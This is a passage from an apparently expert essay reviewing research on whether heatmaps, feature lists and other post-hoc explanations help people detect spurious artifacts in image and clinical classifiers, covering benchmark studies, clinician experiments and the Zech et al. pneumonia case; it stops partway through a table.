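When Adebayo and colleagues knew where to look, the faulty classifiers' heatmaps pointed to the tag, with similarity to an ideal, tag-only heatmap ranging from 0.47 to 0.88. But the heatmaps of sound classifiers pointed to it as well. For the dog photographs, the sound classifier's gradient heatmap was closer to the ideal (0.76) than the faulty classifier's was (0.71). For the knee images, the two classifiers' SmoothGrad values differed by 0.01. A reader who saw the tag highlighted would have learned very little about whether the classifier used it.

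The background blur was harder to find, even for someone looking for it. When the artifact was known, the similarity values were between 0.13 and 0.35, which is weak at best. This fits the requirement that the explanation be able to express the artifact, since a heatmap that highlights a region can't show that the region is blurred.

### The argument from clean images

Adebayo and colleagues conclude from the clean-image comparison that heatmaps do not reveal an artifact the reader doesn't know about. That is fair for guided backpropagation, which had similarity values of 0.64 to 0.75. For the other methods the values were only 0.32 to 0.42, which is weak similarity or barely more on the paper's own scale. On this measure, low values ought to be encouraging, because they mean the faulty classifier's heatmaps differed a good deal from the sound one's even with no tag in the picture.

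The conclusion may still be right, for a reason the numbers don't measure. The engineer has only one classifier, and nobody has trained a version on clean films, so she can't see that its heatmaps would look different. Even if she had both sets of heatmaps, she would have to work out which came from the classifier trained on clean films.

It is also unclear how much of the difference is due to the tag. Two sound classifiers trained from different random starting values would also produce somewhat different heatmaps. Adebayo and colleagues trained five classifiers of each type, so they could have measured this variation, but their tables don't include it. If two sound classifiers also had a similarity of about 0.35, the clean-image values would provide no evidence about artifacts.

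Finally, the measure covers only images without the tag, so it treats a reader who doesn't know about the artifact as one who never sees it. Such a reader fails the first of the four conditions for detection. But if every pre-puberty film in a hospital's collection carries the tag, a reader who inspects random films will soon see it. Only an experiment with people can show whether she would then recognize it as a problem.

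### Concept scores and training examples

Adebayo and colleagues also tested two different forms of explanation. One of them, TCAV, scores how sensitive a class is to a concept that the user supplies. The user collects images that show the concept, such as the wrist or a particular finger joint, and the method looks for a direction in the network's internal activity that separates them from other images. It then measures how the class score responds to a step in that direction. When they supplied the artifact as a concept, TCAV detected the tag and the stripes but not the blur. When they supplied only medical concepts, the scores of faulty and sound classifiers did not differ significantly. So TCAV can reveal the tag, but only if the user thinks to test for it.

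Adebayo and colleagues found that cutting images into segments to find the concepts automatically isolated the tag in only 25% of their examples and didn't work for stripes or blur. LIME's image patches also come from a segmentation algorithm, so a patch might often mix a tag with its surroundings, though this is an inference from another method whose algorithm may differ.

The other form of explanation ranks the training images by their influence on a prediction. When the test image was tagged, a faulty classifier's top-ranked images tended to be tagged too. A reader could notice this if she had chosen a tagged image. The plausibility of such rankings is commonly measured by the share of top-ranked images in the same class as the test image. This share was higher for the faulty classifiers, presumably because the tag made images in the class more alike.

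### The blinded study

In the user study, 200 participants judged dog breed classifiers. Thirty were machine learning researchers and 21 were practitioners, while 99 had limited or no familiarity with the field. Adebayo and colleagues told a randomly assigned group of participants about possible spurious signals and did not tell the rest. Participants saw SmoothGrad heatmaps, TCAV scores, influential training images, or only the predictions, and rated how likely they were to recommend the classifier for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The table gives the median ratings.

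| Explanation | Sound, no warning | Faulty, no warning | Sound, warning | Faulty, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad heatmap | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

No group clearly rejected the faulty classifier without a warning, and only the people who used TCAV did after one, giving it a median rating of 2. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the methods is effective for detecting artifacts the user doesn't know about.

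The explanations had some effect, so I would state the result a little less strongly than it is usually quoted. People who saw only predictions gave the faulty classifier a 4, while people who saw any of the explanations gave it a 3, and each drop was statistically significant. Training images seem to have made people more skeptical in general, since those who saw them also gave the sound classifier a 3. But unwarned users of heatmaps and TCAV rated the faulty classifier a point lower than the sound one. The warning did not widen that gap. A hospital whose committee members all rated a classifier 3 might ask more questions, but it might also go ahead and use it.

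Medians on a five-point scale are also a coarse measure. Participants who were warned but saw no explanations rated the faulty classifier higher than the sound one, which is hard to explain except by chance or by something about the predictions they saw.

How much of this applies to short feature lists is uncertain. Participants did not see LIME lists, and they judged dogs rather than patients. A TCAV score comes with a name, like an item in a feature list, whereas the reader of a heatmap has to work out what is in the highlighted area. If names are the reason TCAV users did best after a warning, named lists might do better than heatmaps. But the warning gave participants an idea of what to look for, and a name is most useful to someone who already has a suspicion.

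*"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models* (2026) describes a more recent experiment in which the researchers also did not tell participants about the model's fault. Crowd workers judged a discriminatory model using explanations that contained more or less "trust junk", such as statistics on the model's accuracy. The researchers searched the workers' written comments for signs that they had noticed the discrimination or the gaps in the explanation. They report that the extra material led people to support the model without good reason. Because the experiment concerns padding around an explanation, it is better evidence about how a display can distract people than about the features it lists.

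### The reply: can an algorithm tell the explanations apart?

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, answered that post-hoc explanations often contain plenty of information about unknown artifacts. They first criticized the similarity measures, using a toy example that compared ideal heatmaps with pure random noise, which can't reveal anything. The clean-image similarity was 0.996 for the noise and 0.991 for the ideal heatmaps, and the artifact-known values were 0.965 and 1.000. The measures barely separated noise from a perfect explanation, so they are of little use for ranking explanations.

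Their alternative replaces the human reader with a second classifier, the detector. For each artifact, they trained 100 faulty and 100 sound image classifiers. They used explanations from 70 of each to train the detector to tell which group an explanation came from. Then they tested it on explanations from the remaining 30 of each, using new images. The Explainer Divergence Score is the detector's accuracy on this test, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

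The score has a basis in information theory. If the detector is as good as possible, its average error, measured in bits, is

$$\text{loss} = 1 - D_{JS}(\text{faulty}, \text{sound}),$$

where $D_{JS}$, the Jensen-Shannon divergence, is 0 if the two groups produce the same explanations equally often and 1 if their explanations never coincide. In practice the detectors were seldom good enough for this equation to hold, so Cardozo and colleagues report plain accuracy.

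The score was tested on two collections of computer-generated shapes. The artifacts were a small square in the corner, a vertical stripe, and noise over the whole image. With integrated gradients heatmaps, the detector was right 72% to 83% of the time on the simpler collection and at least 98.7% on the other. Influential training images did better than heatmaps on the simpler collection and worse on the other, with scores from 0.68 to 0.89 across both. A method that extracts concepts scored between 0.57 and 0.74.

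The most surprising scores came from images that had no artifact and belonged to a class the artifact didn't mark. An ideal heatmap of these images would show only the shape for both groups of classifiers, and the detector scored at chance on ideal heatmaps. On real ones it scored 0.59 to 0.69 for the first collection and 0.98 or more for the second, so something about training on altered images had changed the heatmaps even in images like these. Cardozo and colleagues note that these heatmaps show no obvious signal a person could use.

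So the explanations did contain the information, but extracting it required 140 classifiers labeled as faulty or not, and anyone who can produce those labels has already identified the artifact. The engineer has a single classifier of unknown status. A detector trained on stripes and squares might help her if it could also recognize a hospital tag, but the published scores come from detectors trained and tested on the same artifact. Even a detector that could do this would only indicate that something was wrong. She would still have to find out what it was, which is what a feature list is supposed to show.

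Unlike Adebayo and colleagues, Cardozo and colleagues did not test people, so their result is compatible with the blinded study. They also say that the information is often imperceptible to users. The simulated reader, which got far more out of LIME than people did, showed the same gap between the information an explanation contains and what people get from it.

### Tests in which the true features are known

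Both papers assume, not always correctly, that a faulty classifier's explanation ought to highlight the artifact. A classifier might use the tag together with the bones, and then a heatmap that shows both would be correct. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, found this problem in an earlier benchmark with dogs and birds on telltale backgrounds. A classifier could do well on it using the animal, the background, or both, so nobody could say which features a correct explanation should show.

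To solve this, they keep each label with probability $r$ and flip it otherwise, so that no classifier can expect to be right more than $\max(r, 1-r)$ of the time from the original content. Then they add an artifact that matches the new labels. With $r = 0.5$, the labels are random with respect to the original content, so a classifier with near-perfect accuracy must be using the artifact.

They did this with photographs of similar bird species and five artifacts: a watermark, blur, pixel noise, and changes of brightness or hue. Of 100 classifiers, 70 reached a test accuracy above 95%. For these they measured how much of the total attribution fell inside the altered region $F$:

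$$\text{Attr\%}(F) = \frac{\sum_{i \in F} |s_i|}{\sum_{i=1}^{D} |s_i|},$$

where $s_i$ is the score of pixel $i$ and $D$ is the number of pixels. The region counts even in images without the artifact, because a classifier can treat a missing watermark as evidence too.

The share of attribution inside the altered region should be close to 100%. None of the methods, including LIME and SHAP, achieved this consistently. SHAP did best, averaging 69% when the altered region covered 40% of the image, where a random heatmap would get 40%. A pixel inside the region therefore received about 3.3 times as much attribution as a pixel outside. That is enough to draw attention to the right area, but almost a third of the attribution went to parts of the image that could not have helped the classifier. Some artifacts were also harder for the methods than others. Marco Tulio Ribeiro, a co-inventor of LIME,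 was one of the researchers on this study.

Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, ran a comparable test on text, the form closest to a short list of words. They added made-up words to film reviews and online comments. In the simplest version, one word indicated the label. In another, the word indicated the label only if a second word was also present, and in a third, the label depended on the order of two words. Adding the altered texts made the datasets 20% larger.

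To verify that the classifiers had learned the artifact, Bastings and colleagues tested them on texts where only the planted words predicted the label. The classifiers were right at least 99.7% of the time, while classifiers trained on the original data scored 50%. On the original test texts, the altered classifiers' accuracy fell by at most 0.6 percentage points, so an ordinary accuracy check would not have revealed the artifact.

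They then measured how many of the planted words each method ranked at the top, and how long a list had to be to include them all. A shorter list would miss at least part of the artifact. The results depended heavily on details that users rarely think about, such as whether a method explains the probability or the raw score behind it. Some of the most popular configurations did poorly even with a single planted word, while a gradient method that others had dismissed as too simple did remarkably well on one type of network. In one unaltered film review, one method ranked "eastwood" as the most important word and LIME ranked it as the least important, so a developer checking whether the classifier relied on Clint Eastwood's name could have found support for either answer.

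The planted words were also conspicuous strings that do not occur in normal writing, and real shortcuts can be subtler. Bastings and colleagues mention sentiment classifiers that largely ignore a review if it contains a rating such as "3 out of 10". A list containing "3", "out" and "10" would be a good clue to that shortcut. But if the label depended on the order of two ordinary words, a list could include both words without showing that their order mattered.

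### Conspicuous features

The false alarms in the tag experiment suggest that heatmaps highlight a tag simply because it stands out. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues tested this directly in *Feature salience* by putting a pale, translucent watermark on photographs of cats and dogs. In one training set, the watermark appeared on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats, so it helped to predict the label. In another, it appeared on half of each, so it didn't help. The third had no watermarks.

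The classifiers trained on data where the watermark was predictive did use it. Their area under the ROC curve (1 is perfect, 0.5 is chance) was 0.92 on similar data but fell to 0.79 when the watermark was equally common on cats and dogs. The area stayed at 0.89 for the classifiers trained with the watermark equally common on both.

All five attribution methods gave pixels in the watermark roughly twice the importance of an average pixel, whichever training set the classifier was trained on. Whether the test image contained a watermark explained 45% to 67% of the variation in this ratio, while whether the watermark had been predictive or useless during training explained 2% to 3%. An edge-detection filter, which uses no information from the classifier, produced similar pictures.

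Clark and colleagues then reversed the brightness scale, so that high values meant dark pixels. The photographs looked the same and the classifiers performed equally well. But two of the methods, including a version of SHAP, now assigned the watermark less importance than the same area without a watermark. That version of SHAP multiplies the classifier's sensitivity to a pixel by the pixel's distance from a baseline value, here zero, and reversing the scale moved bright pixels close to zero.

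A second experiment changed the brightness of whole images of animals and vehicles. Classifiers trained on a predictive brightness difference dropped from 0.97 to 0.64 when it stopped being predictive, so they had relied heavily on this artifact. Yet for most methods, the importance given to brightness tracked how bright the test image was and did not differ notably between classifiers that relied on brightness and those that didn't.

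These results seriously undermine the use of a highlighted tag as proof of a shortcut, but they do not quite show that the heatmaps are false. Clark and colleagues test whether attribution tracks information about the label, but a heatmap's fidelity depends on whether it shows what influences the output. A watermark can influence a classifier that never learned to associate it with dogs. Classifiers trained without watermarks scored somewhat lower when half the test pictures had one (0.87) than when none did (0.90), so part of the importance the heatmaps gave the watermark may have been accurate. A classifier trained on watermarks that do not predict the label may also use those pixels to subtract the watermark from the animal underneath, which is harmless. It is harder to defend the heatmaps' results for the reversed brightness code in these ways.

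Clark and colleagues used one type of network and each method's default settings, and they did not test LIME. LIME could have a similar bias, since graying out a patch changes it more if it stood out from the gray. Health records have no bright or dark entries, so a lab value can't stand out in this way, although SHAP scores for tables also depend on the baseline. Given these findings, the artifact-known values in the earlier benchmarks probably overstate how well the methods work, because a white tag on a dark film is the kind of artifact that heatmaps would highlight anyway.

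### Does the order of cases matter?

A reader who inspects several explanations may also be swayed by the first few. If those look sensible, she could relax and miss a bad one later. A 2021 study by Nourani and colleagues found a similar effect. People who saw a system's successes first relied on it too much, and people who saw its errors first underrated it. But participants in that study chose which cases to inspect and could not correct the system.

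In *Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-based Interaction* (AAAI 2026), Pesenti, Bogani and colleagues tested 713 people. Participants saw blurred photographs, each with a box marking the region that had supposedly led a fictitious classifier to detect a face. They had six seconds to confirm each box or drag it onto the face.

In the first experiment, 359 people checked 40 images, and 60% of the boxes were correct. For one group, the share of correct boxes rose from 40% in the first half to 80% in the second. For another it fell from 80% to 40%, and for the rest it stayed constant. The quality of the corrections was almost identical across the groups, with participants' boxes covering an average of 75% or 76% of the true face area in each.

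The order did have one small effect. When a box was wrong and the face was hard to make out, people who had seen many errors early on kept less of the model's box (19% overlap, compared with 24% in the other groups). They didn't seem aware of this, since all groups rated the model's accuracy and trustworthiness about the same.

In the second experiment, 354 people completed two sessions and were told in between that the model had been updated. In the first session, 40%, 60% or 80% of the boxes were correct, and the second session was the same for everyone. Earlier experience did not significantly affect how much people agreed with the model in the second session, and it affected the accuracy of their corrections only minimally. Pesenti and colleagues suggest that people may reset their expectations when they hear of an update.

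This is reassuring for developers who want users to correct explanations one after another, and it suggests that the order in which a method such as submodular pick presents cases is a minor concern. But the task was much easier than finding an artifact, because everyone knows what a face looks like and the instructions specified exactly what a correct box should contain. Even so, participants did not undo every error. Some of the wrong boxes overlapped the face by a quarter, so perfect corrections in the first experiment would have left an average overlap of 12.5% with the model's wrong boxes, but the actual overlap was 18%. In the second session of the other experiment, it was 31%, compared with about 19% for perfect corrections.

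## Studies of clinicians using faulty models

A hospital committee can use explanations to decide whether to adopt a classifier. After the hospital adopts it, a doctor has to make a good decision about one patient. The participants who said whether they would recommend a dog classifier were doing the committee's task. Other researchers have given clinicians the doctor's task and made some of the advice wrong.

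A doctor may notice that a classifier relies on a hospital tag and still misdiagnose the patient, because she can know the advice is worthless without knowing what the illness is. She may also overlook the tag but reject the advice because it conflicts with a lab result. Diagnostic accuracy therefore shows whether explanations protect patients, but it is only indirect evidence about whether the explanations reveal artifacts.

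### Diagnosis with a biased model

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues ran a randomized experiment with hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states (*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, 2023). The clinicians read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, each of which included symptoms, examination findings, lab results and a chest radiograph. They then judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease had caused the failure.

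They assessed two patients without help, which gave a baseline. For six others they saw a model's predictions, three from a standard model and three from a model that was systematically biased. The researchers randomly assigned each clinician to see the predictions alone or with heatmaps. In all, 457 clinicians completed at least one case, 231 of them in the group without heatmaps and 226 in the group with them. (The abstract also reports 241 women, or 57.7%, which implies a total of about 418, presumably because some clinicians left that question blank.)

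The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes one biased model that gave a high probability of pneumonia to any patient aged 80 or older. Its heatmaps highlighted irrelevant regions, such as bones whose low density indicated the patient's age. In one example, the heatmap highlighted the collarbones, chest bones and vertebrae instead of the lungs. Some clinicians diagnosed pneumonia, although the patient did not have it.

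| | Accuracy | Change from baseline, in points (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| No model | 73.0% | – |
| Standard model, predictions only | 75.9% | +2.9 (0.5 to 5.2) |
| Standard model with heatmaps | 77.4% | +4.4 (2.0 to 6.9) |
| Biased model, predictions only | 61.7% | −11.3 (−15.5 to −7.2) |
| Biased model with heatmaps | 63.9% | −9.1 (−13.2 to −4.9) |

The confidence interval for baseline accuracy is 68.3% to 77.8%, and the other accuracies in the table are the baseline plus the reported change. With the biased model, clinicians who saw heatmaps were 2.3 percentage points more accurate than those who didn't, but this difference was not statistically significant (confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2).

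So the heatmaps clearly did not undo the harm, and it is less certain whether they reduced it a little. Suppose the heatmaps led some clinicians to disregard the biased model entirely, returning them to the baseline, and had no effect on the rest. A gain of 2.3 points out of a possible 11.3 would then mean that about 20% of clinicians disregarded the model. At the upper end of the interval the share would be 64%, and at the lower end the heatmaps would have made matters worse. The heatmaps were also associated with a 1.5-point gain for the standard model, so there is little sign that they were especially useful when the model was wrong.

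A short feature list might have been easier to understand than the heatmap. It could have shown "age: 84", whereas readers of the heatmap had to infer bone density from a bright collarbone, and then age from bone density. But the list might also have aroused less suspicion, since older people really are more prone to pneumonia. Both points are inferences, because the clinicians saw only heatmaps.

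The heatmaps may have had so little effect because clinicians didn't look at them or had too little time. Clinicians who did look may not have understood what the highlighting meant, or may have taken any highlighted area as support for the prediction.

### Attention and time

In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI* (2024), Nagendran, Festor and colleagues recorded where 19 intensive care physicians looked while treating simulated patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The room contained a mannequin, a vital signs monitor, a paper chart and a large screen. Physicians prescribed a dose of intravenous fluid and a dose of vasopressor (a drug that raises blood pressure). The screen then showed doses recommended by a fictitious AI, and the physicians could change their prescriptions. For two of the six patients, the recommended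 doses were dangerously high or low.

Every recommendation came with four explanations. The one closest to a short feature list ranked the five most important inputs. The others gave the predicted effect on mortality, the advantage of the recommended dose over alternatives, and three influential training cases. None was a heatmap, although Ud Din and colleagues' review calls them saliency explanations.

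Physicians' eyes settled on the AI screen an average of 962 times when the advice was unsafe and 704 times when it was safe. They settled on the explanations an average of 94 times with unsafe advice and 75 times with safe advice, not a significant difference. Nagendran and colleagues conclude that greater attention to the explanations does not clearly explain why physicians rejected unsafe advice.

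This is weak evidence that physicians ignore explanations. The increase from 75 to 94 is 25%, and the researchers say their study was too small to detect such a difference reliably. More importantly, each patient's explanations were identical whether the advice was safe or unsafe, so reading them more closely could not have exposed the error. Physicians did look at the explanations. The feature ranking received 3.3 times as much gaze as its share of their view would predict. That was the lowest figure of the four explanations, but a chart takes less reading than a paragraph. Physicians' ratings of an explanation's usefulness did not correlate with how much they looked at it, which is another reason to be careful with satisfaction ratings.

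The evidence that people skip explanations is stronger for laypeople. Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, asked people online to predict whether university students would graduate or drop out. Participants made a first choice, saw an AI's suggestion, and then made a final choice. Most also saw feature weights, shown as colored highlighting, a bar chart or text. The researchers hid an instruction to choose the wrong answer in one explanation, and 87% of participants missed it. In 44.8% of cases, people spent less than five seconds on the explanation.

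The researchers concede that they hid the instruction too well. It also appeared in an easy case, where the AI agreed with everyone's first choice. Participants spent about half as long on their final choice when the AI agreed with them as when it disagreed. This could make artifacts much harder to find. A classifier that relies on a hospital tag is usually right at the hospitals that supplied its training data, so a doctor there who reads its reasons only when she disagrees with it will skip most of the lists that show the tag.

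It is unclear whether more time would help. Spillner and colleagues' participants were right in 75.1% of cases when they made their final choice within two seconds and 66.8% when they took more than 20 seconds, but they probably spent longer on hard cases. A proper test would randomly vary the time available, which neither the eye-tracking study nor the online study did.

### Understanding the highlighted regions

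Sarah Jabbour, first author of the pneumonia study, suspects that comprehension is part of the problem. In the University of Michigan's account, she says clinicians have to understand both the explanation and what it communicates. A doctor can see that a collarbone is highlighted and still not know what this implies about the model. The doctor might think the highlighting was imprecise, or that the model had found something in the bone that radiologists overlook.

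The accuracy figures don't show how many clinicians had this difficulty. The researchers could have asked the clinicians after each case what they thought the model had relied on, as Ribeiro and colleagues did with the wolves and huskies. A clinician who answered "the patient's age" and still diagnosed pneumonia would have looked at the heatmap and understood it, so her error would need another explanation. A clinician who couldn't answer might not have looked at the heatmap or might not have understood it, and eye tracking could show which.

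Adding detail doesn't reliably help. Ud Din and colleagues report that clinicians in the breast cancer study mentioned earlier were also less accurate with more detail than with the simplest display.

### Reasons that make wrong advice convincing

*How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections* (Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues, 2021) reports the most relevant experiment on short lists. In it, 220 clinicians, 195 of them in psychiatry, chose antidepressants for patients in short written descriptions. Five specialists had scored 24 drugs for each patient, giving 1 to the best choices, 0.5 to fair ones and 0 to the worst. A clinician's accuracy was the score of the drug they chose.

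Each clinician made five choices without advice and twelve with it. The researchers wrote the advice themselves and labelled each recommendation as coming from a different model, so that clinicians wouldn't form a view of one model's overall accuracy. In a third of the cases, the top recommendation was a poor choice, such as venlafaxine for a patient with hypertensive heart disease.

Some recommendations came with a list of four aspects of the patient's medical history. Others came with prescribing rules written by experts, such as favoring sedating drugs for patients with insomnia. A third group came with a placebo explanation, which said only that the recommendation was based on the patient's diagnostic codes, and the rest had no explanation. Without any recommendation, clinicians' average accuracy was 0.357.

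| Explanation | Accuracy with correct advice | Accuracy with wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.394 | 0.298 |
| Placebo | 0.357 | 0.311 |
| List of four features | 0.397 | 0.262 |
| Prescribing rules | 0.390 | 0.327 |

Clinicians made significantly worse choices when they received wrong advice with a feature list than when they received no advice. Jacobs and colleagues say this shows that explanations can make overreliance worse. But isolating the effect of the list requires a comparison with the same wrong advice given without an explanation. The difference there was 0.036, and the paper does not report it as significant. Each clinician saw only one wrong recommendation with each type of explanation, so the estimates are imprecise.

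The results do give a reason to doubt that the list protects clinicians from wrong advice. Clinicians who saw wrong advice with the list had the lowest accuracy in the table, yet they rated that advice as no less helpful than wrong advice with other explanations or none. Their confidence also barely changed, averaging 3.65 out of 5 with correct advice and 3.62 with wrong advice. Jacobs and colleagues suggest that the list may have been persuasive because it contained little information and was easy to read, citing Lombrozo's work on people's preference for simple explanations.

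The experiment was more a test of whether the lists persuade clinicians than of whether they reveal artifacts. No real model produced the lists, and they contained facts from the patient's history rather than an artifact such as a hospital tag. Clinicians could reject the advice only by knowing which drugs suit which patients.

There is no sign here that the mere presence of an explanation made wrong advice convincing. If it had, the placebo should also have lowered accuracy, but accuracy was slightly higher with the placebo (0.311) than with no explanation (0.298). However, Nagendran and colleagues cite an experiment in which advice influenced non-clinicians more when it came with an explanation, whether the explanation was good or bad.

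Evidence on SHAP is less direct. Ud Din and colleagues describe a 2025 study by Bergomi and colleagues in which ten clinicians received predictions with several kinds of explanation, including SHAP, and followed the predictions 86% of the time. In one passage of their paper this is the rate for deliberately misclassified cases, but in another it seems to cover all predictions, so it isn't clear how often the clinicians accepted wrong ones.

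### Nonsensical reasons for insulin doses

He, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes*, tested ten-item lists with eight clinicians. Their method extends Shapley values to pairs of features, so an item can describe the joint effect of, for example, yesterday's insulin and the blood glucose that followed. The clinicians chose insulin doses for patients with type 2 diabetes in 40 cases, first on their own, then with the model's recommended dose, and finally with both the dose and the list.

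| | On their own | With the dose | With the dose and list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average difference from specialists' dose (units) | 1.14 | 1.01 | 0.89 |
| Confidence (out of 10) | 7.18 | 7.79 | 8.49 |

The doses the clinicians chose with the list were significantly closer to the specialists' doses than those they chose on their own, mainly because the four less experienced clinicians improved. But adding the list to the recommended dose brought no significant further improvement. The clinicians saw the same cases in every condition, and the conditions came in the same order, at least a week apart, so practice may account for some of the gain. Their confidence increased from each condition to the next.

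In ten further tests, the researchers kept the recommended dose but shuffled the features and weights in the list. Experts checked that the shuffled lists made no medical sense, and nobody told the clinicians about the shuffling. The benefit of the explanations shrank and sometimes became negative, especially for the less experienced clinicians.

This suggests that the clinicians read the lists. If they had ignored them, or been reassured by any list at all, shuffling the items should have made little difference. But the study had only eight clinicians and ten cases, and its measure of benefit combines accuracy with confidence. A clinician who sensibly becomes less confident after seeing an absurd reason can therefore lower the score. The researchers also corrupted the explanation and left the model alone, which is the reverse of what happens with an artifact.

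The unshuffled lists have another problem. To make them agree with medical knowledge, He and colleagues changed how the method estimates the weights $\alpha$. Instead of minimizing only the error of the imitation, it minimizes

$$\text{imitation error}(\alpha) + \sum_k \lambda_k\,\text{constraint}_k(\alpha),$$

where each constraint penalizes a kind of explanation that doctors consider unreasonable and $\lambda_k$ sets the strength of the penalty. After this change, the lists included 80.6% of the features that experts considered most influential, up from 58.6%. The insulin model itself did not change, so this was a gain in plausibility and possibly a loss of fidelity. One of the constraints discourages large weights on missing records. If the model did rely on gaps in the record, which can reflect a ward's routine more than a patient's condition, the constraint would help to hide an artifact.

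### Models with ordinary errors

In *Evaluating the clinical utility of artificial intelligence assistance and its explanation*, Jin, Fatehi and colleagues (2024) studied a model that grades gliomas, a type of brain tumor, with 88.0% accuracy. They asked 35 neurosurgeons to grade 25 MRI scans each. According to a preprint by Jin and Fatehi, the researchers chose SmoothGrad heatmaps after comparing how truthfully 16 explanation methods represented the model.

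Ud Din and colleagues found that neurosurgeons graded 82.5% of scans correctly on their own, 87.7% with the model's predictions, and 88.5% when heatmaps were added. The gain from heatmaps was not statistically significant and amounts to one more correct grade in every 125 scans. Of the changes that explanations prompted, 31% were wrong. The neurosurgeons ended up about as accurate as the model, as one would expect if they mostly adopted its predictions. If the heatmaps had helped them catch many of the model's errors without causing new ones, the neurosurgeons should have been more accurate than the model.

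In a larger mammography experiment with 92 radiologists and 2,760 decisions, Ud Din and colleagues likewise report that neither heatmaps nor heatmaps with numerical attributes reduced reliance on incorrect suggestions. The numbers make the second display somewhat closer to a feature list, but the researchers designed the explanations by hand.

Clinicians may also ignore the AI altogether, in which case an explanation can hardly protect or mislead them. In an emergency department that used a model to read chest X-rays during the COVID-19 pandemic, 45 physicians saw predictions with heatmaps and did not change their diagnoses.

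### Where explanations helped

Of the 34 studies in Ud Din and colleagues' review that explicitly measured effects on decisions, 23 reported improvements. Many of the 23 don't isolate the effect of the explanation, so they may not contradict the experiments above. A doctor who sees a prediction and a heatmap may improve because the prediction is right, as the neurosurgeons did. Several of the other studies were small, including two that found better accuracy with attribution methods but had only nine and four readers.

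The two studies that found protection against wrong predictions used displays other than ordinary attributions. In one, 16 readers saw similar past cases, and their accuracy rose from 78.8% to 80.9%. In the other, ten clinicians saw evidence for and against a diagnosis. Their accuracy improved, and their trust better matched whether the AI was right. Ud Din and colleagues think these displays work because readers have to compare alternatives, which they can't do by glancing at a highlighted area.

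A LIME list can also include evidence against a prediction, such as "no fatigue" in the flu example, and might encourage some of the same comparison. But its items describe the model's behavior, so if the model relies on an artifact, the items for and against the prediction could all be medically irrelevant. Similar past cases give the doctor information about the patient's condition that doesn't depend on the model's reasons, so they might improve her diagnosis without revealing what is wrong with the model.

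### Explanations as a regulatory safeguard

Regulators have treated explanations as a way to catch errors. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) oversees AI software used in health care. When the pneumonia study appeared in December 2023, FDA guidance called on developers to make a model's logic as transparent as possible so that clinicians could review it, according to the University of Michigan. The agency may have revised its wording since then. Some researchers interpret the European Union's data protection law as requiring an account of how an algorithm reached a decision before that decision affects patient care.

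Nagendran and colleagues say this safeguard assumes that a clinician who receives unsafe advice will read the explanation, notice that it is deficient or doesn't justify the advice, and reject the advice. Transparency guidance can ensure that she has an explanation, but the later steps depend on her. In the pneumonia study, clinicians were still 9.1 points less accurate than without the model, even though the information was on the screen.

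An auditor with more time and other tools could still use the same heatmaps to decide what to test, but transparency is a poor reason to assume that a doctor will catch the model's errors at the bedside. Ud Din and colleagues recommend trials that deliberately include incorrect predictions and measure whether clinicians detect them. A regulator could require a developer to run such a trial before claiming that explanations make its system safer.

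## Case reports: how artifacts in medical classifiers were found

A trial with deliberately wrong predictions can only include faults that somebody has thought of. Hospital data also contain unintended artifacts, and researchers have reported finding several in medical classifiers. If a feature list or heatmap first made the researchers suspicious, the explanation worked as Ribeiro and colleagues hoped. If they already suspected an artifact, for example because the classifier had done badly at another hospital, the explanation only helped them identify or illustrate it.

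### Pneumonia and the identity of the hospital

*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) describes a neural network trained on chest radiographs from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center. The researchers also tested it on films from a hospital network in Indiana. According to the labels, 34.2% of the Mount Sinai films showed pneumonia, compared with 1.2% of the NIH films and 1.0% of the Indiana films.

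They measured performance by the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the probability that a random film with pneumonia gets a higher score than a random film without it.

| Test films | AUC |
|---|---|
| Mount Sinai and NIH together | 0.931 |
| Mount Sinai only | 0.805 |
| NIH only | 0.733 |
| Indiana | 0.815 |

The network did better on the two hospitals together than on either one alone. In the combined test set, most pairs of films with and without pneumonia have one film from Mount Sinai and one from NIH, and the network can rank such a pair correctly just by recognizing the hospital. Ranking the films by their hospital's pneumonia rate, without looking at them, gives an AUC of 0.861.

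The network did about as well in Indiana as it did within Mount Sinai, so the drop from 0.931 to 0.815 reflects a first score that was not a fair measure of how well it detected pneumonia, rather than a loss of skill at a new hospital. The Indiana figure is imprecise, since only 39 of those films showed pneumonia. Networks trained at a single hospital had a different problem. One trained at Mount Sinai fell from 0.802 there to 0.717 at the NIH, and hospital identity can't explain that fall because it doesn't help to rank films that all come from one place.

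The suspicion therefore came from tests at other hospitals and from the unequal pneumonia rates. Zech and colleagues trained a second network only to recognize which hospital a film came from. It was correct for more than 99.9% of the test films from Mount Sinai and from the NIH. Its heatmaps highlighted, among other things, a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the field of view to mark the patient's left or right side.

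These heatmaps explain the second network, not the one that detected pneumonia. They also make the artifact look smaller than it was. The second network divided each film into 49 regions, and in a sample of NIH films, an average of 35.7 regions were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty. The token stood out only after the researchers subtracted the average over all regions. This is a real case like the earlier invented example of scanner grain. A list of the few strongest patches would probably include the token, but cropping it out would leave most of the artifact in place.

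To confirm that the unequal rates were the cause, the researchers built five training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. The overall pneumonia rate was 5% in every set, and only each hospital's share of the cases varied.

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai / NIH | AUC at the training hospitals | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|
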